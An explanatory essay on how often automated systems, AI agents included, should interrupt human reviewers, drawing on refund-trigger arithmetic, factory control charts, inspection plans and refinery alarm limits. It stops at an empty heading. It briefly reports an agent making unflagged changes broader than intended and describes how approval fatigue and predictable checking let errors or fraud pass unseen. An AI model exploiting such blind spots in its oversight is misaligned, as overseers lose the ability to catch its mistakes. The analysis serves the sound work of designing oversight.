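# Exception-based review: how often to interrupt the people who oversee automated systems

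## What exception-based review is and why its frequency matters

In exception-based review, an automated system acts on routine cases and a person reviews only those that meet a set condition. Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that decides 10,000 refunds a day (an invented example, like all the refund figures below). If a clerk had to approve every refund before it was paid, an eight-hour day without breaks would allow just under three seconds for each, and the clerk would probably approve them without examining any. If the agent instead paid ordinary refunds by itself and stopped for the clerk only when something looked wrong, say 85 times a day, the clerk would have more than five and a half minutes per case and could open the order history and check the amount. But the clerk would never see the other 9,915 refunds, and some of those would be wrong.

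How well the arrangement works therefore depends heavily on how often the system interrupts people. An *interrupt* is any alert, alarm, page or approval request that calls for a person to stop and judge a case. The *trigger* is the rule or score threshold that determines which cases interrupt someone. At the shop, it might be a plain rule, such as "the refund is larger than the original payment". It might also be a cut-off, where a program rates the risk of each refund from 0 to 100 and sends everything at 60 or above to the clerk. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses such a score for AI coding agents. Actions that score below the threshold run at once, and the rest wait for a person.

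### Approving, reviewing exceptions, auditing

"Human in the loop" is a loose term for several arrangements that differ in when a person reviews cases and how many they review. Under approval of every case, the system does nothing until a person agrees. Under exception-based review, the system goes ahead with most cases and waits for a person only on those that set off the trigger. Under audit afterwards, the system acts on every case, and a person later checks the record or a sample of it. An audit can find a wrong refund and lead to new rules for the next day, but the money has already gone, so auditing alone suits actions that are easy to undo.

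TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at Extreme Networks, describes such an audit. A software agent repairs a network fault at 2 a.m. without notifying anybody, and in the morning a person reads a summary of the changes, backed by the logs. At another organisation, an agent makes a similar repair at 4 a.m. but also makes three other changes that are broader than anyone intended, and its constraints don't require it to flag them. The person who reads the logs there also assumes that all is well. This is a vendor's illustration, not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that audits are weak because the reader can review only what somebody arranged to log.

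Aviation researchers make a similar distinction between *management by consent*, where the automation may do nothing without the pilot's explicit agreement, and *management by exception*, where it can start actions on its own. Management by exception is a looser term than exception-based review, since the automation may or may not alert the pilot. *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception under high workload or time pressure, and for tasks of low criticality. The shift is easy to defend for low-criticality tasks but harder to defend under high workload, because a busy pilot has the least attention left for noticing what the automation has done, and 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had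 surprised them. The survey recorded pilots' preferences and did not test which arrangement lets fewer errors through.

An organisation can also use different arrangements for different types of decision. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes Dan Leiva, the founder of an AI advisory firm, who roughly sorts decisions by how much human involvement they need: an agent can route parcels by itself, a person reviews a shipping return that the agent flags as an exception, and a person must make the final decision where law or ethics is at stake. The reviewer's options also vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two settings in Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building AI agents. In one, the user confirms a proposed action. In the other, control returns to the user, who can change the details or add context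 before anything runs. At the shop, a clerk using the first setting could only approve or reject a £240 refund, while a clerk using the second could cut it to the £90 that the customer actually paid.

### Taylor's exception principle

The idea is older than computers and is usually called *management by exception*. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who promoted "scientific management", gave an early statement of it in *Shop Management*, first published in 1903. Taylor (1911) described a manager at a big firm who is overwhelmed by "an ocean of letters and reports". The manager thinks he should initial or stamp each one, and feels that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Under Taylor's "exception principle", he instead receives short comparative summaries. An assistant reads even these first and points out every departure from past averages or from the standard. The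 manager then has time to consider broader policy and judge the people under him.

The automated versions leave out some of this. Taylor's assistant read all the summaries, whereas at the shop a score threshold replaces the assistant and nobody reads the refunds below it. Taylor's manager also kept an overview of the whole business, with the exceptions marked on it. And Taylor wanted the especially good exceptions pointed out as well as the especially bad ones. The good ones are easy to forget when a trigger is meant to stop harm, but a day with almost no refund requests for a product that usually gets dozens might well mean that the request form has broken.

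Taylor was generalising from practice and gave no figures for the principle. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, later gave a formal argument for something close to it. In his model, when it is difficult to match a problem with somebody who knows how to solve it, a natural arrangement is a hierarchy in which production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and specialists deal with the exceptional or harder ones. This explains why experts should spend their time on exceptions, but the theory is about difficulty, and a harmful case need not look difficult. A fraudster who knows the shop will make a false claim look as ordinary as possible. The trigger can only pick out cases that look unusual, so it will miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones.

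### How many interrupts are real

A *false alarm* is an interrupt for a case that turns out to need no action. A *miss* is a harmful case that passes, either because the trigger raised no interrupt or because the reviewer approved it. The *base rate*, which screening researchers call prevalence, is the share of all cases that are harmful. *Precision* is the share of interrupts that concern a harmful case, so it is also the chance that the case on a reviewer's screen is harmful.

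Precision follows from three quantities: the base rate, the catch rate (the share of harmful cases that set off the trigger) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that set it off). Take the shop's 10,000 refunds and suppose that 50 of them are wrong, a base rate of 0.5%. A broad trigger catches 90% of the wrong refunds, which makes 45 interrupts. It also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 5% of the 9,950 correct refunds is about 497 more. The clerk gets about 542 interrupts, of which 45 are real, so precision is about 8%. In general:

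precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

The number of cases cancels out, so precision is the same for a shop with a hundred refunds a day and one with a million, as long as the three rates don't change. A stricter trigger for the same shop might catch only 70% of the wrong refunds, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The table compares both triggers with a clerk who approves everything, which is equivalent to a trigger that flags every case.

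| | Every refund | Broad trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Interrupts a day | 10,000 | about 542 | about 85 |
| Wrong refunds among them | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 8% | 41% |
| Wrong refunds that raise no interrupt | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Time per interrupt (one clerk, eight hours) | 3 seconds | 53 seconds | 5 min 39 s |

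About eleven in twelve of the broad trigger's alarms are false, even though its false-alarm rate is only 5%, because that rate applies to the correct refunds and there are 199 of those for every wrong one. For the same reason, catching more of the harm does little for precision when harm is rare. If the broad trigger caught all 50 wrong refunds, precision would only rise from 8% to 9%. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% while keeping the catch rate at 90% would raise precision to about 47%. But a shop that only moves the threshold on an existing score cannot reduce false alarms without also lowering the catch rate. Here, the strict trigger leaves ten more wrong refunds unreviewed than the broad one.

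Precision also changes with the error rate, even if the trigger stays the same. In a bad week with 200 wrong refunds a day, the broad trigger's precision is about 27%. If the shop fixes the cause and only five wrong refunds a day remain, precision drops below 1%, and the clerk spends the day on some 500 false alarms to find four or five errors. As the system improves, its interrupts therefore become less worth reading unless somebody resets the trigger.

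All of this assumes that a refund is simply right or wrong. That is mostly fair for refunds, since somebody can check the order, but less so for other decisions. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different temperaments and label the same 125 coding-agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one marked 45, so the share needing attention was 30% by one standard and 64% by the other. Role-playing models are a weak stand-in for human reviewers, and Turan presents them only as a proxy. But if human reviewers differ in this way, some alerts will be useful to one reviewer and false alarms to another, so precision will depend on whose judgment is used to measure it.

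### Review capacity and ritual review

False alarms matter mainly because they use up a reviewer's attention. *Review capacity* is the number of cases a reviewer can examine in a period before accuracy falls. Turan illustrates it with two guards for the same coding agent, one that sends five actions a day to a person and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second guard's reviewer is tired and used to approving, and approves a later harmful action along with the rest. Turan suggests that most people would still call the second guard safer. Turan then simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed capacity and gets worse with every case beyond it. The shape of that decline is assumed and has not yet been fitted to data on people reviewing agents, and real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh.

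The refund figures show how much the frequency of interrupts matters. If the clerk with 85 interrupts catches all 35 wrong refunds among them, the clerk with 542 must catch at least 35 of the 45 wrong refunds (78%) to do as well, with 53 seconds for each case and eleven correct refunds for every wrong one. Some clerks might manage that. The better setting depends on how fast accuracy falls as interrupts increase and how much each missed refund costs, and neither can be determined from the trigger.

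When the load stays above capacity for long enough, the likely result is *ritual review*, which leaves a record of approval but no longer depends on what is in the case. The clerk would approve a wrong refund just as readily as a correct one, and the records would still look healthy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the slide towards ritual review "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for the wider condition in which agents act faster than their overseers can follow, and warns that it can be under way long before any particular failure gets through.

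A high approval rate does not show whether reviewers are still checking cases. If 50 of 10,000 refunds should be rejected, a clerk who judges every refund correctly approves 99.5% of them, only half a percentage point less than a clerk who approves them all without looking. On a day with few bad refunds, the gap could be too small to notice. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which is consistent with reflexive clicking but also with careful reading of commands that were mostly safe. An approval rate is informative only alongside an estimate of the share of cases reaching the reviewer that should be rejected. With the strict trigger, 41% of interrupts are real problems, so a clerk who approved 97% would be missing most of them.

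Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose better signs. One is review time that shrinks while the approval rate holds steady, or that fails to grow as cases become more complex. Another is a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. A falling rate of disagreement may also be a sign, though it could equally mean that the agent has improved. The most direct evidence comes from planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches, because the right answers are already known. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a clerk who knows that the shop times each review can leave the page open without reading it.

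Mitchell and colleagues also raise a concern about a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed it in a deployed system. Developers often judge and retrain agents on signals such as user approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of review even harder.

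### Interrupt rarely, and say why

Exception-based review can fail because the system interrupts so often that people stop looking, or so seldom that harm goes unseen. The first failure is easier to notice, because a clerk with 500 false alarms a day will complain and the shop can count the interrupts. The 15 wrong refunds below the strict trigger don't appear in anyone's queue, so the strict trigger will look like a success unless a customer, an accountant or a deliberate check finds them. Any claim that fewer interrupts made review better therefore needs some evidence about the cases that didn't cause an interrupt.

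A system can address both failures by interrupting reviewers rarely and explaining why it interrupts them. Interruptions should stay within review capacity, but their number should not be pushed towards zero. Each one should tell the reviewer what set off the trigger and what will happen if the reviewer agrees. A clerk who sees only "Approve refund 8841?" has nothing to judge, but "This refund is £240 and the customer paid £90" shows the clerk what is wrong. Taylor's comparative summaries gave the reason for each exception, because the assistant marked it against an average or a standard.

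*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents working on users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to a mode that allows every action without asking, rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't explain what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. These counts cover only reported problems, so they can't be used to calculate how often prompts fail, but they do show that frequent prompts and lack of explanation are separate complaints.

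Interrupts can be too frequent or poorly explained, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. At 542 interrupts a day, the clerk still has only 53 seconds for each, however well it is explained. A rare interrupt that gives no reason forces the clerk to reconstruct the case from scratch. Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations can also be wrong, and that a reviewer who sees the system's recommendation first is more likely to go along with it. One of their remedies is to have reviewers record their own decision before the recommendation appears. In the shop, the clerk would see the two amounts straight away, but would see the agent's verdict only after entering their own.

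## Setting a false-alarm rate with factory control charts

Factory statisticians have been deciding how often to interrupt people since the 1920s. They often choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first and calculate the trigger from it. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, traces their main tool, the *control chart*, to a memo that Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories issued in May 1924. A control chart follows samples from a process, so it can show that an error rate has risen, but it can't pick out a single wrong refund. Its advantage is that whoever sets the alarm limits can calculate how often false alarms will occur and how long a real change will go unnoticed.

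### Sample, plot and mostly do nothing

Suppose a machine fills bottles with 500 ml of juice on average. Engineers measure bottles while the machine runs normally to learn the average fill and how much it varies. Shewhart's rule of thumb was to collect at least 25 samples of four before concluding that a process is stable. The engineers then draw a centre line at the average and a control limit on each side, usually three standard errors away. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average when only chance is at work. If single bottles have a standard deviation of 2 ml, the average of four bottles has a standard error of 1 ml, so the limits are 497 ml and 503 ml.

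From then on, an operator measures four bottles every hour and plots their average. If the point falls inside the limits, the operator leaves the machine alone; otherwise, somebody looks for the cause. NIST describes written action plans, sometimes with a flowchart for the particular process, so the person who gets the alarm knows what to check.

The limits are meant to separate two kinds of variation. *Common causes* are the many small influences that are always present, such as slight changes in pressure. *Special causes*, also called assignable causes, are specific problems that somebody can find and fix, such as a worn valve. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, treat a point outside the limits as a sign of a potential special cause, which still needs investigation.

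Correcting small deviations can make results more variable. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who promoted Shewhart's methods, showed this with the *funnel experiment*. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a mark on a table, and the marbles scatter around the mark even though the funnel stays still. The person then moves the funnel after each drop to cancel the last miss. If a marble lands 3 cm too far right, the funnel moves 3 cm left. But that miss was due to chance, so the next marble will scatter around a point 3 cm left of the mark. Each landing now combines its own random error with that of the previous drop, which doubles the variance and makes the spread about 41% wider. A manager who loosened the refund rules after every wrongly refused claim and tightened them after every wrongly paid one could make refunds less consistent in the same way.

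A control chart can raise no alarms even when quality is unacceptable, because "in control" only means predictable, as NIST points out. If a refund agent gets 5% of its decisions wrong every week, a chart based on its past performance will treat 5% as normal. Somebody has to decide separately what error rate is tolerable.

### False alarms against slow detection

If each sample has a probability p of falling outside the limits, the chart produces an alarm after 1/p samples on average, which statisticians call the *average run length*. This is the average gap between false alarms while the process is unchanged, and the average time to detection after it changes.

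With limits three standard errors from the centre, 0.27% of independent, normally distributed points fall outside by chance, so a false alarm comes about once in 370 samples. If the average fill rises by one standard error, the upper limit is two standard errors above the new average, and about 2.3% of samples cross it, so detection takes about 44 samples. With limits at two standard errors, the same shift takes about 6 samples to detect, but false alarms come about once in 22 samples.

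With hourly samples, the wider limits give a false alarm every 15 days on average and take nearly two days to detect the shift. The narrower limits detect it in about six hours on average but give a false alarm almost every day. Individual waits vary a lot. With the wider limits, there is a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in the first 100 samples, and one shift in ten would still be undetected after 100 samples.

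Setting control limits at three standard errors is a convention. NIST calls the underlying level of risk "purely arbitrary" and leaves the choice to management. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that most research assumes an average of 200 or 370 samples between false alarms, and argue that the number should depend on the consequences of false and missed alarms. For a chart of dengue-related mosquito counts, for example, researchers set the average time between false alarms at ten years.

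The false-alarm rate also applies to each chart separately. A plant with 100 independent charts and hourly samples would get six or seven false alarms a day with limits at three standard errors, and about 109 with limits at two. One engineer might cope with six or seven but surely not 109, so some control rooms set alarm limits by human workload instead. When there are many charts, Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend ranking the alarms so that people deal with the most critical ones first.

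Taking larger samples less often can both reduce false alarms and detect small shifts sooner. If the operator measured 16 bottles every four hours instead of four every hour, the number of bottles would stay the same but the standard error would fall to 0.5 ml. The 1 ml shift would then be two standard errors, which takes about 6.3 samples to detect, or 25 hours instead of 44. False alarms would come every two months instead of every two weeks. However, a large fault, which hourly samples would usually reveal within a couple of hours, might go unnoticed for four hours until the next sample.

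### Combining evidence from several samples

A single-point trigger ignores patterns. If eight averages in a row fall slightly above the centre line, something has probably changed even though no point is near a limit. The Western Electric rules, named after the American manufacturer, therefore add three triggers to the usual one:

- two of the last three points lie more than two standard errors from the centre, on the same side
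- four of the last five lie more than one standard error away, on the same side
- eight in a row lie on the same side of the centre line.

On its own, the eight-in-a-row rule would detect a shift of one standard error after about 19 samples, compared with 44 for the usual limits. But it would also cause a false alarm about once in 255 samples, in addition to those from the usual limits. Together, the two triggers give a false alarm roughly every 150 samples. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) provides a method for calculating such figures exactly, and NIST cites it for the full set of rules, which gives one false alarm every 91.75 samples. NIST adds that some users keep the extra rules but put less effort into investigating their alarms.

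A control chart can detect small shifts faster without raising more false alarms. In *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart*, Klein replaced the usual trigger with rules that require two points beyond a closer limit, both on the same side. Klein also compared these rules with an exponentially weighted moving average, which combines all the samples so far and weights recent ones most.

| Trigger | Average samples between false alarms | Average samples to detect a shift of one standard error |
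|---|---|---|
| One point beyond 3 standard errors | 370 | 44 |
| One point beyond 2 standard errors | 22 | 6 |
| Two in a row beyond 1.78 | 370 | 26 |
| Two of three beyond 1.93 | 370 | 23 |
| Exponentially weighted moving average | 370 | 10 |

The moving average detects the shift more than four times as fast as the standard chart, with the same number of false alarms. Klein suggests that the method had not spread far beyond the chemical industry because the calculations looked too complex for the shop floor. That complexity matters less when software does the calculations. But moving averages respond more slowly to a single extreme point, so Zwetsloot and colleagues support using a standard chart alongside one that accumulates evidence.

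### Choosing limits by cost

In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan proposed choosing the control chart with the lowest expected cost. Goel, Jain and Wu (1968), in *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*, showed how to solve Duncan's model for the sample size, the time between samples and the width of the limits together. A simplified version, with only the width of the limits left to choose, shows how the reasoning works.

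Suppose the bottling plant samples hourly, and the process average shifts by one standard error once for every 1,000 hours of stable running. Limits at three standard errors would give about 2.7 false alarms and 44 hours of bad production before the shift is detected, while limits at two would give about 45 false alarms and 6 hours of bad production. If an hour of bad production costs £200 and each false alarm takes £50 of somebody's time, the wider limits cost about £8,900 and the narrower ones about £3,500. If the plant instead has to stop the line to investigate each false alarm, at £1,000 a time, the wider limits cost about £11,500 and the narrower ones nearly £47,000. The machine is equally reliable in both cases, so the best false-alarm rate depends partly on the cost of investigating an alarm.

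This method's results depend on the accuracy of its inputs, and a plant may know what a search costs without knowing how often the process will shift or by how much. The frequency of shifts can also change over time. *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), a Virginia Tech thesis, used Duncan's model to relate the best sampling interval to the current rate of disturbances and proposed a procedure for switching intervals.

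### Inspection that changes its own frequency

In 1943, Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart's at Bell Labs, published a simpler way to adjust inspection. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out the steps. An inspector checks every item until a specified number in a row, i, are good. The inspector then checks only a fraction, f, of the items until a defective one turns up, then goes back to checking every item.

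Take i = 100 and f = 10%, and suppose that 1% of items are defective. It takes about 173 items on average to get 100 good ones in a row. The sampling period then lasts 1/(f × p) items on average, where p is the share that are defective, a result that Shankar and Mohapatra credit to Dodge. Here that means 1,000 items, of which the inspector checks 100. In a full cycle the inspector therefore checks 273 of 1,173 items, or 23%. The general formula is:

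average share inspected = f ÷ [f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i]

The table uses the same plan at different defect rates and assumes that the inspector replaces every defective item found with a good one.

| Defective before inspection | Average share inspected | Defective after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The most defects get through at a moderate defect rate, when defects are common enough to matter but rare enough that the process still spends long periods on sampling. For this plan, the worst long-run average is about 1.1%. These averages are reliable only over a long enough run. In simulations by Mayureesawan, the formulas for Dodge's plan were very good approximations on production lines of at least 2,000 items.

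Under the plan, an inspector who normally checks 11% of items may suddenly have to check nearly all of them, which could exceed review capacity just when quality is worst. Missed defects also reduce the amount of inspection. If the inspector in the 1% example noticed only half of the defects, the runs of apparently good items would be longer, so the share inspected would fall from 23% to about 15%. An inspector who approved everything would soon be on 10% sampling permanently, and the records would make the product look excellent.

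Dodge's guarantee also assumed a steady process. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still limits the average share of defects without that assumption, but the limit can be much higher. If a process made only good items during full inspection and only bad ones during sampling, an average of nine bad items would pass before the inspector checked one. Each cycle of 110 items would then let through nine bad ones, or about 8%. A machine is unlikely to behave like that, but a fraudster might if they can tell when the shop is checking every claim.

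*Acceptance sampling* applies a similar idea to batches, or lots. The inspector checks a sample from each lot and uses the result to accept or reject the whole lot. In one of NIST's examples, the inspector checks 52 items and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. A lot with 1% defects passes 99.8% of the time, one with 5% passes 74% of the time, and one with 10% passes 22%.

The US military standard for this, MIL-STD-105, adds *switching rules* that move inspectors between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. They start on normal inspection and change to tightened if two of five consecutive lots fail. They return to normal after five lots in a row pass. After ten passes in a row on normal inspection, they can move to reduced if some other conditions hold. Inspectors can tighten inspection without checking more items. If the inspector in NIST's example allowed two defects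 instead of three, a lot with 5% defects would pass 51% of the time instead of 74%, while a lot with 1% would still pass more than 98% of the time.

Unlike Dodge's plan, these rules wait for repeated failures before changing the level of inspection. One unlucky lot therefore doesn't cause a surge of work, but a real decline may continue for several lots before inspection tightens. Dodge wanted the strictness of inspection to depend on the importance of the inspected characteristic as well as on past quality, so a good record on £10 refunds would be a poor reason to stop checking £5,000 refunds.

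### Where AI decisions break the assumptions

The calculations for Dodge's plan assume that every item has the same probability of being defective and that defects occur independently. Derman, Johns and Lieberman define statistical control by these two conditions in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. AI decisions can easily violate both conditions.

A developer may update the model, and users may start sending it different cases. NIST advises recalculating control limits after a major process change, but warns that frequent changes to the limits make the chart useless, because it no longer compares the present with a stable past. At one sample a day, Shewhart's 25 samples take 25 days to collect, so if the developer updated the model every month, the chart would have a valid baseline for only about five days before the next update.

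Zwetsloot and colleagues treat regular maintenance as a separate phase of using a control chart and compare it to maintaining machine-learning models. They describe an escalator-monitoring system in which some false alarms led to changes in how the operators select and process the data. New escalators and changes in maintenance policy may require further updates. Frequent false alarms can therefore mean that the baseline is out of date, which telling staff to pay closer attention won't fix.

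Errors by AI systems are also unlikely to be independent, since the same fault can affect every similar case. Suppose a shop checks all 1,000 refunds in one category each day and finds five wrong on average. If the errors are independent, a limit at three standard errors gives a false alarm about once in six months. But suppose there is one fault a day on average, and each fault produces five identical wrong refunds. The average is still five, but the count now exceeds the same limit about every 12 days, although nothing has changed. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that correlation over time can also cause many misleading alarms. The usual remedy is to model the pattern first and chart only the deviations from the model's predictions, which requires enough stable data to fit the model.

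Factory methods also need someone who can recognise a defect. An operator can measure a bottle in seconds, but it may take weeks to learn whether a loan decision was wrong, and for some decisions reviewers never agree. If a firm replaced a lenient reviewer with a strict one, and the two differed as much as Turan's simulated reviewers, its control chart would show the agent's problem rate more than doubling even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

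## Limits on plant alarms and on-call pages

A control room may have thousands of instruments, each with its own alarm, and one fault can set off many alarms at once. Refineries and chemical plants now set targets for the total number of alarms per operator, partly because of a 1994 accident in Wales.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven. Lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit. Staff shut down most of the affected plant but kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Roughly five hours after the first disturbance, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and 26 people suffered minor injuries.

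Liquid collected in one of the cracking unit's vessels because the outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. As pressure rose, the vessel vented into the flare system, which burns off excess gas. A drum that separates liquid from this gas overfilled, and liquid entered a corroded outlet pipe, which broke.

In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even with the alarms split equally, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm. Many of the alarms were unnecessary, and the system did little to separate urgent ones from the rest, so the operators missed the warnings that liquid was building up.

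The UK's Health and Safety Executive concluded that the excess of alarms made the operators' response less effective, but its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists other failures. The control-panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. The company had not maintained its equipment and instruments adequately, and had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might have given the operators time to work out what was wrong, but would not have opened the valve or repaired the pipe.

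Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators dealt with at least three or four hundred alarms a day. Investigators of one incident there counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

### What counts as an alarm

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. The International Society of Automation later issued a standard, ISA-18.2, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. HSE treats the British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice, according to its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

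ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) calls the need for a response one of the most important principles of alarm management. A message that a pump has started normally is not an alarm under this definition, because the operator has nothing to do. Yet plants often use alarms for such notifications, according to a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021). These messages interrupt operators needlessly even when every sensor works correctly, so better sensors won't reduce them.

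Operators also need enough time to respond. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recommends setting alarm levels so that operators can finish their response before the situation gets worse. Suppose a tank fills at 2 cm a minute and an operator needs 15 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and stop the flow. The alarm must sound when the liquid is at least 30 cm below the top. An alarm set 60 cm below the top would give the operator twice as long, but ordinary variations in the liquid level would set it off more often.

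To apply the definition, a team at the plant reviews each alarm in a process called *rationalisation*. The team works out what could cause the alarm, what the operator should do, how long that would take and what would happen if nobody responded. If an alarm requires no action from the operator, the team removes it or moves the information to a log. The team prioritises the remaining alarms by the severity of the consequences and the time available. Emerson, an automation company, gives a target of about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms were high priority, the label would not help an operator decide which to answer first.

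The team also looks for "chattering" and "stale" alarms. An alarm set at 80°C will chatter if the temperature keeps moving between 79.9°C and 80.1°C, and can sound hundreds of times for the same condition. The usual fix is to make the alarm clear only when the temperature has dropped further below the limit, say to 78°C. Stale alarms stay on for more than a day, so operators learn to ignore them. Emerson's targets are no chattering alarms and fewer than five stale ones on any day.

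### How many alarms are too many

EEMUA's 1999 guide set a goal of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal operation. It described two in ten minutes as manageable and five as probably too demanding. For the first ten minutes after a plant upset, it described fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 20 as hard to cope with. ISA-18.2 adopted similar figures.

IChemE defines an *alarm flood* as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Because this limit is lower, a rate that hovers around ten doesn't count as a series of separate floods. At Milford Haven the final rate was about 250 alarms in ten minutes, shared between two people.

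The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared EEMUA's recommendations with typical figures from four groups of plants:

| | EEMUA | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Average standing alarms (still active) | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |

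At 2,000 alarms a day, one arrives every 43 seconds. Some surveys found lower rates. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites an industry consortium's study of 37 consoles, which found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, or about 330 a day, and an HSE study, which found an average of five per ten minutes. How far plants are from the target therefore depends a great deal on which plants a survey covers.

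A daily average can also hide a burst of alarms. A plant with 144 alarms a day might have one every ten minutes, or none for 23 hours and then 144 in the last hour. Emerson's targets therefore also call for fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods to contain more than ten alarms. That still allows about 43 such periods in a 30-day month, or roughly seven hours in total.

### Experiments with operators

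EEMUA published its alarm limits more than ten years before two experiments at Louisiana State University tested them. In Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator*, human-factors engineer David Strobhar says a limit of ten alarms in ten minutes sounds reasonable but asks why the number should be ten. The Center for Operator Performance, a group of plant operators and automation vendors he works with, commissioned the experiments to find out.

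Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, asked 39 student volunteers to respond to alarms on a pipeline simulator. Each completed five scenarios with the alarms listed chronologically and five with them grouped by priority. The rate varied from one to 20 alarms in ten minutes. Response times were about the same at one, two, five and ten alarms, but much longer at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority helped most at the highest rate, where the improvement was about 40%, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. The students also maintained their response times for high-priority alarms by neglecting low-priority ones.

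In the second experiment, Buddaraju's *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at rates of 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30. Chemical Processing reports an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest, where alarms began to queue.

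At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds. If each takes 26 seconds of an operator's time, the operator can finish only about 23 and falls behind by about seven every ten minutes. At 15 alarms per ten minutes and 19 seconds each, alarms take up slightly less than half of the operator's time.

The two groups are hard to compare directly because a third of the students' alarms were high priority, compared with 5% of the operators'. A student with ten alarms therefore had more urgent ones than an operator with 30. When the operators repeated part of the student experiment, they were no faster than the students at ten alarms in ten minutes but about twice as fast at 20. Experience therefore seems to help most when there are many alarms, and a test with few alarms may not show who could handle more.

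Strobhar and his co-author, Craig Harvey, conclude that the official targets are conservative. That seems fair for the limit of ten after an upset, but the experiments provide little support for the target of one in normal operation, since the students did just as well with ten. The better argument for the lower target is that plant operators also have to monitor the process, adjust it and talk to colleagues, whereas participants in these experiments only had to answer alarms.

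The experiments varied how many alarms people received, but not how many were worth answering. An operator who has had 50 false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alarm even with plenty of time, and studies of clinicians' responses to alerts suggest the same. An hour on a simulator is too short to show how months of useless alarms affect an operator.

Even a well-designed alarm doesn't guarantee the right response. HSE's *Control systems* gives a typical assumption that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. A plant may achieve one in 100 if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring all three. These figures are assumptions for designing safety systems, not trial results. They imply that a plant that needs a failure rate below one in 100 shouldn't rely on an operator's response alone, however few alarms it has.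 An automatic shutdown may be better.

### Google's limit on incidents

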